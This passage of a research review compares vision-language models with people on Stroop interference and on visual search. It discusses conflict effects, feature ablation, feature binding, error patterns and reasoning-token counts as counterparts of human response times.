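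Hu points out that the first conflict may simply make the task clearer. When the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" fits both reading and colour naming, but when it is RED in blue ink, the answer "blue" fits only colour naming and so gives the model a worked example of the right task. Worked examples changed which N-back task some models did, so this is a serious rival explanation.

Research on people has faced a related problem. Participants show less interference on lists with many conflicts, perhaps because they exert stronger control or because they have learned which response usually goes with which item. *In Support of a Distinction between Voluntary and Stimulus-Driven Control* describes how Bugg and Chanani included items that conflicted exactly half the time, so that such learning couldn't help. The effect shrank from 62 milliseconds to 39 but didn't disappear. A comparable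 test for models would put the same unambiguous worked example before every pair. If a model still did better after a conflict, it would be harder to attribute that advantage to a clearer task.

Hu also examined the internal features of one model, InternVL 3.5 4B (2025), and found a group that was more active after a conflict. Switching this group off raised the error rate on conflicting words that followed a matching word from 17.5% to 59.2%, and on those that followed another conflicting word from 2.5% to 20.8%. Errors on matching words hardly changed.

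This is the best evidence here for a functional claim, because it shows that the model relies on something to answer correctly under conflict. It is less clear that this is control, since a model that lost the instruction and read the words instead would also keep its score on matching words. After the change, the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, which suggests that the change damaged how it handled the instruction.

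Interference from conflicting words is therefore well established in many models. *Can Rhesus Monkey Learn Executive Attention?* also reports it in monkeys, whose interference on the Stroop task fell with practice. The evidence supports a load claim for the long lists and a broad signature claim for the conflict effect. A mechanism claim would need more evidence, because *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* notes that even in people, response times and error rates are poorly suited to identifying what causes the interference.

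### Searching for objects in pictures

A red letter among black ones seems to pop out, and adding more black letters hardly slows people down. A red T among red Ls and black Ts takes longer to find, because neither colour nor shape alone identifies it. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that people have to bind the features, working out which colour goes with which shape one object at a time. Search time therefore rises with the number of objects.

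Models show the same contrast. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) reports perfect accuracy on pop-out searches with any number of distractors. On searches that required binding, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. The study calls this a human-like capacity limit and attributes it to interference between objects. One open model, Llava 1.5, did too badly at the tasks to be included.

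In the most direct comparison, *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people and three Google models from 2025 (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B) whether a picture contained a plain yellow square or cube among 4 to 256 objects. Across 18 kinds of display, the models' error rates correlated at 0.82 with people's.

That is a close match, but it may be due more to the pictures than to attention. A yellow square among blue ones is easy to find for almost any system that can see colour, while a plain yellow square among faintly textured ones is hard to find for any system that loses fine detail. The correlation would be high even if people and models shared only a sensitivity to these differences.

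The two searches below are more revealing, because the one people found harder was easier for models. The numbers are for a picture with 128 objects, including the yellow square.

| Distractors | Simpler mixture | More varied mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow circles | 64 | 42 |
| Blue squares | 63 | 43 |
| Blue circles | 0 | 42 |
| Yellow objects to check, with the target | 65 | 43 |

People did better with the more varied mixture, while the models did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people ignored the blue objects and searched only the yellow ones, which were fewer. Giving priority to one colour is a good example of selective attention, so the models' opposite result is evidence that they weren't using selective attention as people do.

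The models also made different kinds of mistakes. On the simpler mixture, they missed at most 9% of targets but, with 256 objects, reported a target in over half the pictures without one. On the hardest search in three dimensions, they missed up to 79% of targets and almost never reported one that wasn't there. Part of this difference may be a change in how readily the models answered "present". For illustration, a hit rate of 91% with a false-alarm rate of 54% gives a d′ of about 1.2, and so does a hit rate of 21% with a false-alarm rate of 2%, although the error rates alone would suggest quite different limits.

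People could also take up to 20 seconds, while the models had to answer at once. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested models that can reason before answering. With 32 letters, GPT-4o got 50% of the binding searches right and o4-mini (2025) got 54%. Most of their errors were missed targets. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (both 2026) got 98%. On this task, these newer models no longer have a limit of the size found in 2024.

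Wick then used the number of reasoning tokens a model produced as a rough counterpart to human response time. GPT-5.5 used about 5 more tokens for each extra letter when the target was present and about 3 more when it was absent. People show the opposite pattern. They take 9 more milliseconds per extra letter when the target is present and 26 more when it is absent, because they have to check more letters before ruling it out.

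Wick takes this reversal as a sign that the models don't check letters one by one as people do. But when GPT-5.5 had to find a T among Ls, with all the letters in black, it used 3.8 extra tokens per letter with a target and 12.5 without one, the same order as in people. The reversal is therefore specific to one kind of search. Token counts also depend on training. Claude Opus 4.8 used only three or four tokens on each of the black-letter searches and still got them right.

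Poor eyesight could also explain why a model struggles with crowded pictures, since they contain more small shapes. Wick blurred the crowded displays until the letters were little more than smears, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still found the target. Poor eyesight is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's extra effort. GPT-4o didn't take that test, so the result doesn't explain its failure. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) offers some evidence about older models. Adding visual structure to pictures of three-dimensional scenes raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's search accuracy from 80% to 86%. This didn't make the objects easier to see, so part of the difficulty was probably keeping them separate.

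For the models of 2024 and 2025, these results support a load claim and part of the human signature, the contrast between pop-out and binding. A system that stores several objects in overlapping vectors would show the same contrast, even without anything like selective attention. Wick proposes showing people the pictures too briefly for them to search, to see whether they then perform like the models. Zhang and colleagues' two mixtures would make a good test, because if people still did better with the more varied one, a lack of time would not explain why the models did worse.
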